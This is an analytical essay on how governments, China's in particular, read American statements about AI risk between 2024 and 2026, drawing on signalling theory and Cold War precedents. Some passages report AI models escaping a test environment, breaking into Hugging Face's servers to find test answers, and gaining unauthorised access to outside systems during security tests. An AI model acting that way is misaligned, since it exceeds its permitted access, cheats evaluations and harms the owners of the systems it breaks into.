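Nine countries and the European Commission belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the Biden administration launched in 2024. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) said its members aimed to "advance AI safety" and to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI.

Within days of the American renaming, Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's AI safety institute, gave one of the clearest foreign readings of it. He thought the new name reflected an intention to keep or strengthen American dominance and did not expect it to affect the global network of institutes much, according to Yoo (2025), in *US move won't affect global AI safety institute network*. His reading was commercial and strategic, but he also worried about neglect of safety. Rachovitsa quotes him as saying that "safety risks don’t suddenly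 disappear".

The Australian government says the network's members met in Vancouver in July 2025 with an American representative present. Kim said they discussed changing the network's name to match those of the British and American institutes but dropped the idea because some members objected (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). They also agreed that Britain would take over leadership from the United States after November. Rachovitsa says the Americans and the British proposed the new name, and that the Americans stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises.

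By December the objectors had given way. After a meeting in San Diego, the network adopted its present name, which refers to measurement, evaluation and science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* uses the word "safety" only in the network's old name. The network's stated purpose is now to develop the science of measuring AI, which the government linked to public trust and faster adoption. Kim told MLex, a regulatory news service, that the change was mainly meant to keep up with developments in AI.

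The members probably conceded little to keep the Americans in the network, since a government can measure how well a model helps someone make a pathogen whatever the network is called. But "measurement" covers almost anything, so a future director could drop the work on dangerous abilities without departing from the network's stated purpose.

### "Customers, not partners"

The AI Action Plan provoked more criticism of America's motives than Vance's speech had. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argued that the White House saw the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China would supply. The think tank thought buying American chips, models, software and standards as one package would tie allies into "dependent tech ecosystems", much as Microsoft Office had tied in a generation of office workers.

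Allies have little bargaining power to resist. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, according to Chatham House, while the EU's planned centres and France's own projects together may reach about 2 per cent of global supply in 2027. The think tank saw an opportunity for Britain in American open-weight models, which British companies could build on without annoying Washington. It also noted that the White House had stopped short of calling for global collaboration on AI safety or security, but only in one clause of an article about markets and dependence.

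The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* came to similar conclusions. Kenton Thibaut wrote that the plan describes partners largely as potential customers or obstacles. Iria Puyosa expected poorer countries to see it as confrontational and to hesitate to depend further on a power that seemed uninterested in their development. These are American analysts' predictions about foreign governments, so they are weaker evidence than those governments' own actions.

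By 2026 some British parliamentarians were worried that the United States might cut off Britain's access to American AI. One of them, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, said that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make its Mythos and Fable models unavailable to anyone who was not an American citizen. The parliamentarian complained that the White House had gone from no regulation to "100% control", and asked the British government for red lines and the promised AI bill. The government was by then spending £1.6 billion on Britain's own AI firms and hardware. The risk that an ally might withhold something important at short notice could be reason enough for such spending, even for a country that didn't think its ally reckless.

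### What people abroad told pollsters

In 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, the EU and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. It interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April, according to IT-Online, and ran separate surveys in the United States. Respondents could choose a lot of trust, some, not too much or none.

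Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that in the median country, 37 per cent of people trusted the United States to regulate AI and 48 per cent did not. The figures were 53 and 34 per cent for the EU, and 27 and 60 per cent for China. Most European countries in the survey distrusted the United States on this question, whereas at least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted it.

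These figures do not show that foreigners thought America reckless, because Pew's question doesn't separate the reasons for distrust. Someone might distrust American regulation because it is too weak, because it favours American companies or because they dislike Trump. General feelings about the country clearly mattered a lot. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, against 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53 per cent of people on the political right trusted it, against 15 per cent on the left.

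China's low score supports the same conclusion. People trusted China less than the United States, even though China had just signed the Paris statement on safe AI and the United States had refused to. Nigerians, Kenyans, Indonesians and South Africans tended to trust both powers.

The poll also cannot measure how the year's rhetoric affected foreign opinion, because Pew began interviewing before Trump took office and finished its interviews outside the United States in April, before the American institute changed its name or the White House published its plan. To find out whether people consider the American government reckless, a pollster would have to ask something like whether it would accept a serious risk of disaster to build the most powerful AI first, and then ask the same question about China.

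### Burnham's line in the sand

In late 2026, Britain again raised the risk of losing control of AI. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on governments to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would commit members to AI that people can correct, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and keeping the technology away from bad actors.

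The renamed institute supplied much of the argument. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute published a letter at Burnham's request, warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. So the institute had continued to work on loss of control after the word "safety" was removed from its name, as Kyle had said it would.

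Burnham blamed the speed of the technology and pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind for information. His office's account contains no criticism of the American government. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had pitched Britain in September as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, a role that makes it hard for him to call one of the parties reckless. He also needs the Americans more than any other party, because most of the companies whose models worry him are American.

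## When do a government's words change what a rival believes?

A rival can learn about a government's character from its words only if a government of a different character would probably not have said them. Vance's Paris speech is evidence of recklessness only if a careful government would have been less likely to give it, and the larger that difference, the stronger the evidence. How much the speech should have changed minds in Beijing therefore depends largely on what reasons other than recklessness could explain it.

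### A worked example

Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks, before the speech, that there is a 40 per cent chance that the American government is reckless. The analyst expects a reckless government to give such a speech with probability 0.9. Call any other government careful, and let *p* be the probability that a careful one would give the same speech, perhaps to please voters and technology companies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the new belief as

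(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × *p*).

If *p* is 0.6, both terms in the denominator equal 0.36 and the belief rises to 50 per cent. If *p* is 0.2, the second term falls to 0.12 and the belief rises to 75 per cent.

| Chance that a careful government gives the speech | Belief afterwards that America is reckless |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 92% |

With these invented numbers, two analysts could hear the same words and start with the same suspicion, but end at 50 and 75 per cent because they hold different views of American domestic politics. The higher value of *p* seems more realistic for Vance. He had voters who resented content moderation and companies that feared regulation, and even his French hosts had taken "safety" out of the summit's name.

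The "careful" category in this example includes a government that has never thought much about catastrophe. Suppose the analyst divides the remaining 60 per cent equally between a thoughtless government, which would give the speech with probability 0.9, and one that takes the danger seriously, which would give it with probability 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so the belief in recklessness still rises to 50 per cent. But the chance that Washington takes the danger seriously falls from 30 per cent to 12.5, while the chance that it is thoughtless rises from 30 to 37.5. A dismissive speech can therefore do more to convince a rival that Washington doesn't take the danger seriously than that it is knowingly gambling.

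### What cheap talk can reveal

A statement can carry information even when the speaker faces no penalty for lying. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose decision affects them both. They showed that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

For example, suppose a government's concern about catastrophe lies between 0 and 1, and its rival considers every value equally likely. The rival wants to trust the government exactly as much as its concern deserves, while the government wants 0.1 more trust than that. The rival would suspect the government of exaggerating if it announced an exact figure, but the government can credibly say "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. The rival sets its trust at 0.15, the middle of the lower range, if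 it hears "low", and at 0.65 if it hears "high". A government at 0.3 would like trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Governments below the line do better by saying "low", and those above it by saying "high". If the government wanted 0.25 more trust than it deserved, no dividing line would make its words credible, and the rival would learn nothing from them.

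In this example an admission of low concern is more precise than a claim of high concern, because "low" covers three-tenths of the scale and "high" covers seven-tenths. Vance's line about "hand-wringing" would therefore be quite informative if he had been trying to win China's trust. But he was probably trying to impress Americans and pressure Europeans, which gave him a reason to sound less worried than he was. A government might also want a rival to believe that it will never slow down, so that the rival gives up. In both cases the analyst should discount the dismissive remark.

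Two sides can communicate more through talk when their interests are more closely aligned. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, a sender and receiver with identical interests can communicate everything, while in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, talk conveys nothing useful. The United States and China fall between these extremes because both want to avoid a catastrophe but each wants to lead.

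Crawford and Sobel's evidence is mathematical. Economists have since tested such games in the laboratory and found that players often tell the truth more than the theory predicts (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017, *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey*). But volunteers playing for small sums are poor stand-ins for diplomats, who have more practice at deceiving each other.

Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* gives another reason why words can inform: a threat may damage relations well beyond the issue in dispute, so a government that cares little about the issue has reason not to make one. By that argument, Vance's warning that America would not accept foreign pressure on its technology companies was informative, because it risked a wider quarrel with allies. Playing down AI safety risked much less damage to relations with China, which were already bad.

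### What would a costly signal look like?

A costly signal is an act that a government with different intentions would be unwilling to imitate. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public commitment that will lose them support at home if they break it. In Fearon's game-theoretic model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon admitted that the logic that rules out bluffing does not seem to work in every real case. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders generally avoid tying their hands.

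None of the three American signals required much sacrifice. Vance lost nothing by his speech except some goodwill in Europe. The Action Plan came closest to constraining later policy, since a president who has promised "global dominance" in AI would face criticism at home for slowing down. But that promise commits the government only to racing, and a government that hoped to race safely could have made it too.

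Fearon's theory is about messages that leaders want others to believe, and no American official was trying to convince China that the United States was reckless. The theory is therefore more useful for judging the reassuring parts of American policy, such as tests of whether AI models can help someone make biological weapons. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's two, including costs that a government incurs in instalments, and reports experiments in which each of the four made a signal more credible when the costs were high. An annual testing budget is roughly an instalment cost, but the American centre's budget is so small that a government with no real interest in safety could easily fund it for appearances.

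### Signals, indices and what observers already believe

The political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between signals and indices in his 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. Signals, in Jervis's narrower sense, are statements or acts that a government can easily produce to project an image. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that indices are evidence observers trust because it is too hard to fake or too much a part of the government's nature. Jervis drew partly on the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people manage the impressions they make on one another.

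By this standard, Vance's speech, the institute's new name and most of the Action Plan's text are signals. A good index of recklessness would be whether American officials ask an American company to wait when a test shows that its model is dangerous, and whether the company does. Nobody in Beijing could observe that in 2025. The loss of the institute's staff was closer to an index, because a government that badly wanted the tests would have tried to keep the testers. But a general dislike of spending could also explain the cuts.

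Jervis (1968) argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that decision-makers fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident of their theory. He drew on diplomatic history and psychology. In one experiment, people who briefly saw playing cards with the wrong colours, such as a red spade, took longer to recognise them than normal cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Jervis warned that psychological findings should be applied to governments with care, because states are not individuals.

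Jervis also denied that this habit is necessarily irrational. People could not think at all if they revised every theory to fit every awkward fact, and a government must allow for deception. According to Jervis, even Winston Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted ambiguous evidence to his own theory much as Neville Chamberlain did.

One of Jervis's examples applies closely to the American case. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to break out into the Atlantic and took the ships' course as confirmation, but it was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which followed. People often take evidence as support for their own theory without noticing that it fits another one just as well.

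American talk of winning the race, together with the chip controls, fits both the containment reading and the recklessness reading. A Chinese official who already believed the US was trying to contain China could take Vance's speech as further confirmation without asking whether the Americans were also being careless. Public comments by Chinese officials and experts in 2025 seem to largely follow this pattern. To tell the two readings apart, the official would need evidence that fits one but not the other, such as how Washington treats a dangerous American model that has nothing to do with China.

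Timing may have helped the older belief survive. Jervis suggested that people can more easily fit contradictory information into what they already believe when it arrives in small pieces, and the American signals arrived in February, June and July. He also thought that observers see other governments as more centralised and coordinated than they are. The Commerce Department had been ready to keep "safety" in the institute's name until a few days before the change was announced, but from Beijing the removal could look as if Washington were carrying out a plan that Vance had announced in Paris.

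Jervis also hypothesised that a misperception is easier to correct when people already have the relevant concept. British and French leaders in the 1930s, for example, knew from Napoleon's example that some rulers had unlimited ambitions, but did not think Hitler was one of them. Chinese officials are very familiar with the idea of a hegemon that wants to keep others down. They are much less familiar with the idea of a government that would knowingly risk everybody's survival to be first, so they may need more evidence before they recognise one.

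### Which evidence leaders notice

Keren Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former officials for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how British leaders judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Theories of costly signalling predict that leaders will respond to acts that carry a real burden or risk for the rival and ignore mere words. She found that leaders responded to some of these acts, but disagreed about which ones mattered and gave a lot of weight to personal impressions.

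The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 involved about as much sacrifice as a signal can. It convinced President Jimmy Carter that the Soviet Union was expansionist, partly because he felt that its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had betrayed an understanding they had reached in Vienna that June. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, had been less suspicious of the Soviets and still saw the invasion as an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and four meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev later changed President Ronald Reagan's mind about Soviet intentions, but his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, dismissed Gorbachev's concessions and never changed his. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler's private assurances, which required no sacrifice from Hitler, until German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939.

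Intelligence services, by contrast, inferred intentions mainly from weapons, which they knew how to count. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff calculated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American estimates in the late 1970s predicted that the Soviets would act more aggressively as the military balance moved in their favour. Leaders in all three cases relied little on such reasoning when judging the other side's aims.

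If Chinese leaders work the same way, a remark by Trump over dinner could affect them more than the whole Action Plan. Their intelligence services would probably count chips, data centres and power stations, and the Americans were building plenty of them. Those counts are useful for judging how fast the United States can go, but they are almost no help in judging what risks it will accept.

Yarhi-Milo's evidence applies imperfectly to 2025. All her observers were in Western democracies, because comparable records from other governments are not available, and she left out the kind of public statements that can limit a leader's later choices. She also studied beliefs about aggression, and an observer can correctly judge that a rival has no wish to attack without knowing whether it is careful with its own technology.

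### Mao in Moscow, 1957

The closest precedent for a leader seeming unconcerned about catastrophe is Mao Zedong's speech to a conference of communist parties in Moscow on 18 November 1957. Mao said that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half, but that imperialism would be destroyed and the survivors would all live under socialism.

This sounds far more reckless than anything Vance said, but even a cautious Mao would have had a motive to say it. China had no nuclear weapons, and a weak country that admits it fears the bomb invites others to threaten it. Mao also wanted other communists to stop fearing the United States. In the terms of the worked example, *p* was fairly high.

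Some of Mao's listeners were appalled. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that Antonín Novotný of Czechoslovakia protested that a war would leave nobody alive in his small country. But Khrushchev dictated those memoirs after the Soviet Union and China had quarrelled, and his government's actions at the time suggest less alarm. It had promised China a sample atomic bomb in October 1957 and did not withdraw the promise until June 1959. By then China had shelled the islands held by Taiwan without properly consulting Moscow, the two governments had argued about a joint naval fleet, and Khrushchev wanted a test ban with the Americans. Mao's words may have led Soviet leaders to interpret those later events more pessimistically, but they did not end the nuclear aid by themselves.

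American leaders also came to think Mao reckless. In July 1963 John F. Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop China from building a nuclear bomb, possibly by force, and in August he publicly described the Chinese government as "determined on war". Mao's remarks supported that view, and the Soviet and Chinese governments were soon disputing them in print. But Americans had also fought Chinese troops in Korea and watched China go to war with India in 1962. In *Mao Tse-tung on Strategy, 1926-1957*, the CIA's Sino-Soviet Studies Group reviewed three decades of his strategy rather than judging him by one speech.

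The Johnson administration decided in September 1964 not to attack China's nuclear sites without provocation. China tested its first bomb the next month, promised never to use nuclear weapons first and kept its arsenal small for decades. Mao was much more cautious with the bomb than his talk about it had suggested.

### Reagan and Able Archer, 1983

Reagan's rhetoric about the Soviet Union is a better test of whether repetition matters, because he kept it up for years as president. At his first press conference, in January 1981, he said that Soviet leaders reserved the right to lie and cheat. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and two weeks later he announced a programme to defend the United States against missiles. The Soviets feared that this defence would let the United States strike first and survive retaliation.

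In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to the familiar account, Soviet leaders feared it was cover for a real attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported urgent telegrams from Moscow. The Soviets also raised the readiness of some nuclear-armed aircraft in Eastern Europe. In 1990 a review by the US president's intelligence advisory board concluded that the danger had been real.

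Several historians doubt that NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983 made Soviet leaders fear an imminent attack. Vojtech Mastny questioned the claim in 2009, and Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argued from Warsaw Pact records that the Soviets had followed the exercise closely and understood what it was. A CIA estimate of May 1984 had concluded that Soviet leaders did not expect imminent war. Nate Jones, who edited a collection of declassified documents on the exercise, takes the danger more seriously. Historians have not settled the question, partly because important Soviet military files remain closed.

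Even if the scare was real, it is hard to attribute to Reagan's words. The KGB had begun Operation RYaN, its worldwide search for signs of a nuclear attack, in May 1981, almost two years before the "evil empire" speech. Soviet leaders remembered the German surprise attack of 1941. American ships and aircraft had been probing Soviet borders, and Pershing II missiles that could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes were due in West Germany in November 1983. Reagan's rhetoric was consistent with all of this, so it probably made an American attack seem more plausible.

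RYaN also shows how an intelligence service can produce the evidence it is looking for. Moscow told officers abroad to watch for signs such as blood drives and lights on late in government ministries. According to Gordievsky, officers who did not believe an attack was coming still reported what Moscow had asked for, and their reports made Moscow more concerned. A Chinese ministry that asked its embassies for proof of American recklessness could get plenty in the same way.

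Reagan was surprised to learn that Soviet officials might be afraid of him. Jervis had predicted this kind of surprise, arguing that governments with nothing to hide assume others can see their intentions. American officials in 2025 may have made the same assumption, since they knew their attacks on "safety" were aimed at regulation and content moderation.

### The case for taking dismissive words seriously

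Vance could easily have named the worst danger in his speech, as Peter Kyle did in Munich three days later, and this gives Beijing a good reason to worry. Vance's omission should lower the analyst's estimate of *p*, though perhaps not by much, because Kyle did not have to please Vance's voters.

Other US officials also repeated Vance's message, which showed that his Paris speech was not one speechwriter's mistake. Suppose Vance, Lutnick, the White House in its plan and Kratsios at the United Nations each made a statement that a reckless government was one and a half times as likely to make as a careful one. If the four statements were independent, they would raise the analyst's belief that the government was reckless from 40 per cent to 50, 60, 69 and finally 77. But officials in one administration copy each other. Once Vance had set the line, the others would probably have followed it under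 either kind of government, so their statements should have added little.

Seniority also matters in practice because subordinates act on what senior officials say. When a vice president plays down safety, civil servants learn which projects will get money, and testers with other job offers learn that it may be time to leave. The statement then helps cause the neglect it seemed to reveal. A rival that dismisses it as empty talk could miss a real change in what the government is able to do.

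A government's words are most convincing when they match its actions, and some US actions did match the rhetoric. The administration had cancelled the requirement to report large training runs, created no power to delay a dangerous model and offered China no talks on shared risks. Other actions suggested the opposite, especially the tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Suppose the analyst thinks a careful government would keep those tests with probability 0.8, and a reckless one would keep them for appearances with probability 0.3. News that the tests will continue then lowers the analyst's belief that the government is reckless from 50 to 27 per cent, which more than reverses the effect of the speech. This calculation assumes the analyst believes the tests are serious without seeing the results.

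## Did Chinese readings change when Americans began to speak of AI danger in 2026?

In September 2026 the heads of America's leading AI companies called for slower development because they feared the consequences of moving too fast. Their warnings provide a rough test of how much American rhetoric affects Chinese views. If Vance and other officials had convinced Chinese observers in 2025 that Americans were careless about catastrophe, these warnings should have weakened that belief.

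Chinese readings mostly did not change. Chinese officials and state media repeated their long-standing complaint about containment. The clearest Chinese charges of American carelessness followed an accident at OpenAI in July and Trump's dismissal of the warnings in September. During 2026, Chinese institutions did write more openly about AI as a threat to human survival, but that change began before the American debate.

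### Talks resume in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to restart official talks on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement on 19 May. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since the Geneva meeting two years earlier.

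The Americans described a narrow purpose for AI talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. ORF Middle East's *Chips Without Architecture* quoted him as saying that the United States could hold such talks because "we are in the lead". Trump spoke of possibly working together on guardrails, but The Next Web noted that neither government had said on the record what the guardrails would cover.

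Chinese experts responded with some hope. Concordia AI collected their views in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, and warned that these views were not official policy. Xiao Qian, who had traced the 2025 Action Plan to the "tech right", now argued that talk of an AI race weakened the incentives for safety and increased mistrust. Xiao also feared that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Xiao thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic, so the two sides should begin with narrow subjects such as safety testing methods and ways to communicate about incidents.

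Cai Cuihong of Fudan University observed that each country might make itself less secure by seeking security through a technological lead. Cai favoured exchanges on incidents and testing, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. An essay from CICIR, the think tank close to the security services, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial problems. It cited Anthropic's model Mythos as evidence of how fast AI was advancing.

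In Concordia AI's summaries, none of these experts accused the Americans of indifference to catastrophe. But they were writing around the time of a presidential visit, when a hopeful tone was welcome, so the absence of such accusations is weak evidence of what they thought of American attitudes to risk. Their worries about AI itself are more revealing, and CICIR's came at least partly from what a new model could do.

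Chinese readers had reason to connect American concern about AI with American efforts to stay ahead as early as May, months before the September debate, because the Americans were already discussing safety and chips together. According to The Next Web, Washington had just cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, though none had yet shipped. A note from Fudan University pointed out that a House committee was advancing a bill to restrict China's access to chip-making tools. On 14 May, during the visit, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese developers could use loopholes in the controls to close much of the gap with American models. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire recommended a limited dialogue combined with "maximum pressure on export controls", because he expected Beijing to negotiate in bad faith.

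### An accident in July

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers. *Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong, 2026) described the incident on 24 July on the Chinese-language website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws. Its researchers had relaxed some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but had not given them direct internet access.

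The models exploited a flaw to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, might hold material about the test, and got into its servers. Zhong compared them to a student who leaves the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

Zhong then argued that the European Union regulated AI so strictly that it hurt innovation, while the United States left development to the market and paid little attention to safety. Zhong wrote that the American approach was very likely to "derail" AI and gave the OpenAI incident as an example.

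Chinese commentators had written almost nothing so direct in 2025. Strictly speaking, Zhong accused the Americans only of neglect, without saying that they knew the danger and accepted it. The commentary is still a fairly clear example of the recklessness reading, and it deserves some weight because Zhong was writing in Chinese for readers interested in party theory. But a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website has less authority than an article in the journal, and Zhong closed with the usual objection to stretching the concept of national security.

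American officials had attacked regulation for more than a year, which may have made it easier to blame the accident on a lack of rules. But it took an actual loss of control, which OpenAI itself had reported, to prompt such a direct accusation.

### Warnings with and without China in them

The first American warnings of September were about the technology and had little to do with China. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay arguing that AI was becoming an alien kind of mind and that no laboratory had worked out how to monitor it and keep its aims in line with human ones. Two days later Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

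Chinese outlets relayed both warnings largely at face value. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Sounds the Alarm* (2026), published by Guancha, a popular Chinese news and commentary site, explained Pachocki's argument at length and told readers that people might be losing their understanding and control of AI. The Global Times, which is usually quick to suspect American plots, relayed the Axios story as a "doomsday warning". *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translated the Global Times report, which another state outlet had republished on 10 September.

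The tone changed after the weekend of 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Amodei wrote that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China". But he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by continuing to restrict advanced chips, and thought democratic countries should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the general idea of slowing down.

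Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The Global Times called Amodei's proposals a "Cold War playbook". Two days later, the newspaper published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which three experts said that American company heads and politicians both wanted to protect American dominance, and that "slow down" and "no moratorium" were two ways of doing so. The article appeared just after House Speaker Mike Johnson had ruled out a moratorium on AI, saying that America would lose its edge over China.

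Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader struggling to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down", but predicted that no company would slow down. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, who works at a trade research institute, blamed zero-sum thinking, which Zhou thought could split the world's AI supply chain.

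In the first week, the Americans said that AI might escape control, and Chinese media reported it. In the second, they said much the same thing but also proposed chip controls, and the Foreign Ministry and the Global Times attacked them. This suggests that the Chinese response depended less on whether Americans sounded worried than on what they proposed to do to China. But the comparison covers only a few articles, and Chinese media may have reported the warning without believing it. Editors may also have taken their line from the Foreign Ministry's reply on Monday.

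### Was the containment reading reasonable?

If someone takes both "slow down" and "don't slow down" as proof of the same motive, almost nothing an American says about speed can count as evidence against it. This is an extreme case of what Jervis described as fitting new evidence to old beliefs. But the experts had also read Amodei's proposal correctly, because he did want to preserve America's lead and said so.

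Some invented numbers show how a sincere warning could strengthen the belief in containment. Suppose a Chinese analyst is 70 per cent sure that Americans who speak of AI danger mainly want to hold China back. The analyst thinks that people with that motive would attach chip controls to a call for a slowdown with probability 0.9, while people who simply feared AI would do so with probability 0.45. After reading such a call, the analyst should be

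(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.45) ≈ 0.82,

or 82 per cent sure. The chip controls push the belief up, and the fear expressed in the rest of the essay does nothing to bring it down, because both kinds of author would express it.

Amodei argued for combining the two because, if China would not slow down, a larger American lead would give American companies more time to be careful. According to Qi, he told CBS News that China's possible refusal was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. The controls may therefore have been part of a sincere safety plan, but from Beijing such a plan looks almost the same as a cynical one.

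An actual slowdown would be better evidence than an essay, because a company that delays a product gives up money and perhaps its place in the market. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that Amodei had announced a precautionary slowdown and that Altman had "dialed back" development at OpenAI. Ma was too quick to dismiss such evidence in advance. But outsiders cannot easily see how fast a company would otherwise have gone, so Beijing had no good way to verify the slowdown.

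### Trump and the "very negative forces"

Trump gave Chinese observers stronger reasons to think the American government was careless. On 13 September he compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" who imagined things that would not happen. Asked whether the industry should slow down, he said America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins the AI race "wins". He did mention guardrails. Another Global Times report, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), cited these remarks the next day.

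Chen also quoted Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies. Xin thought the Americans feared China would catch up if they slowed down or tightened regulation. He said they were therefore focusing more on containing China, while safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside".

Xin's remark comes close to the recklessness reading, though it still starts from containment. Xin was saying that the wish to stay ahead of China makes the Americans neglect safety in their own policy, which is a plausible account of what Trump had just said. Fu Ying had connected containment and safety differently in Paris, arguing that American pressure on China ruled out the cooperation needed to control AI.

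Chen supported the point with American companies' own disclosures. Anthropic had reported on 9 September that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. OpenAI had said on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra crossed its "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. The article's first subheading was a warning that a "winner" could not escape the risks.

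Altman had written that no competitive pressure on America "should justify recklessness", and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over what he considered reckless risks, according to ABC News. Such warnings make it hard to say which way the September debate should have moved Chinese opinion. Beijing could see them as evidence that some Americans take the danger seriously. It could also conclude that the people building the technology think it could kill everyone but are building it anyway, and that their president does not want to restrain them.

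Until September, a Chinese analyst could have thought that Trump had never considered AI danger, but it was then clear that he had heard the warnings and rejected them. He said the feared events would not happen, so he was denying the risk, which is not recklessness in the strict sense. But a president who denies a risk may be harder to persuade than one who has not been told about it.

### What Beijing was afraid of

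While the Foreign Ministry was complaining about fearmongering, other parts of the Chinese state were issuing their own warnings. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six risks of AI, including the threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, noted that Chen did not mention human extinction. He was most concerned about social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could damage, and then about cyberattacks that steal sensitive data.

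A security minister with those priorities might hear Amodei and Trump quite differently than an American would. Neither man was much concerned with the stability of Communist Party rule, so neither would have seemed to be addressing China's main problem. That may be another reason the change in American tone had so little effect.

Other Chinese officials had begun thinking about loss of control before Amodei's essay. By 10 September, China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control alongside the biological risks of AI, according to the headline of a Concordia AI brief listed by AI Safety in China (2026). Later that month, a Chinese standards committee issued a third version of its AI safety framework. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that the Anthropic researchers' warnings had drawn attention in China, where policymakers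 were already preparing for some of the same dangers.

### Two summits and an accord

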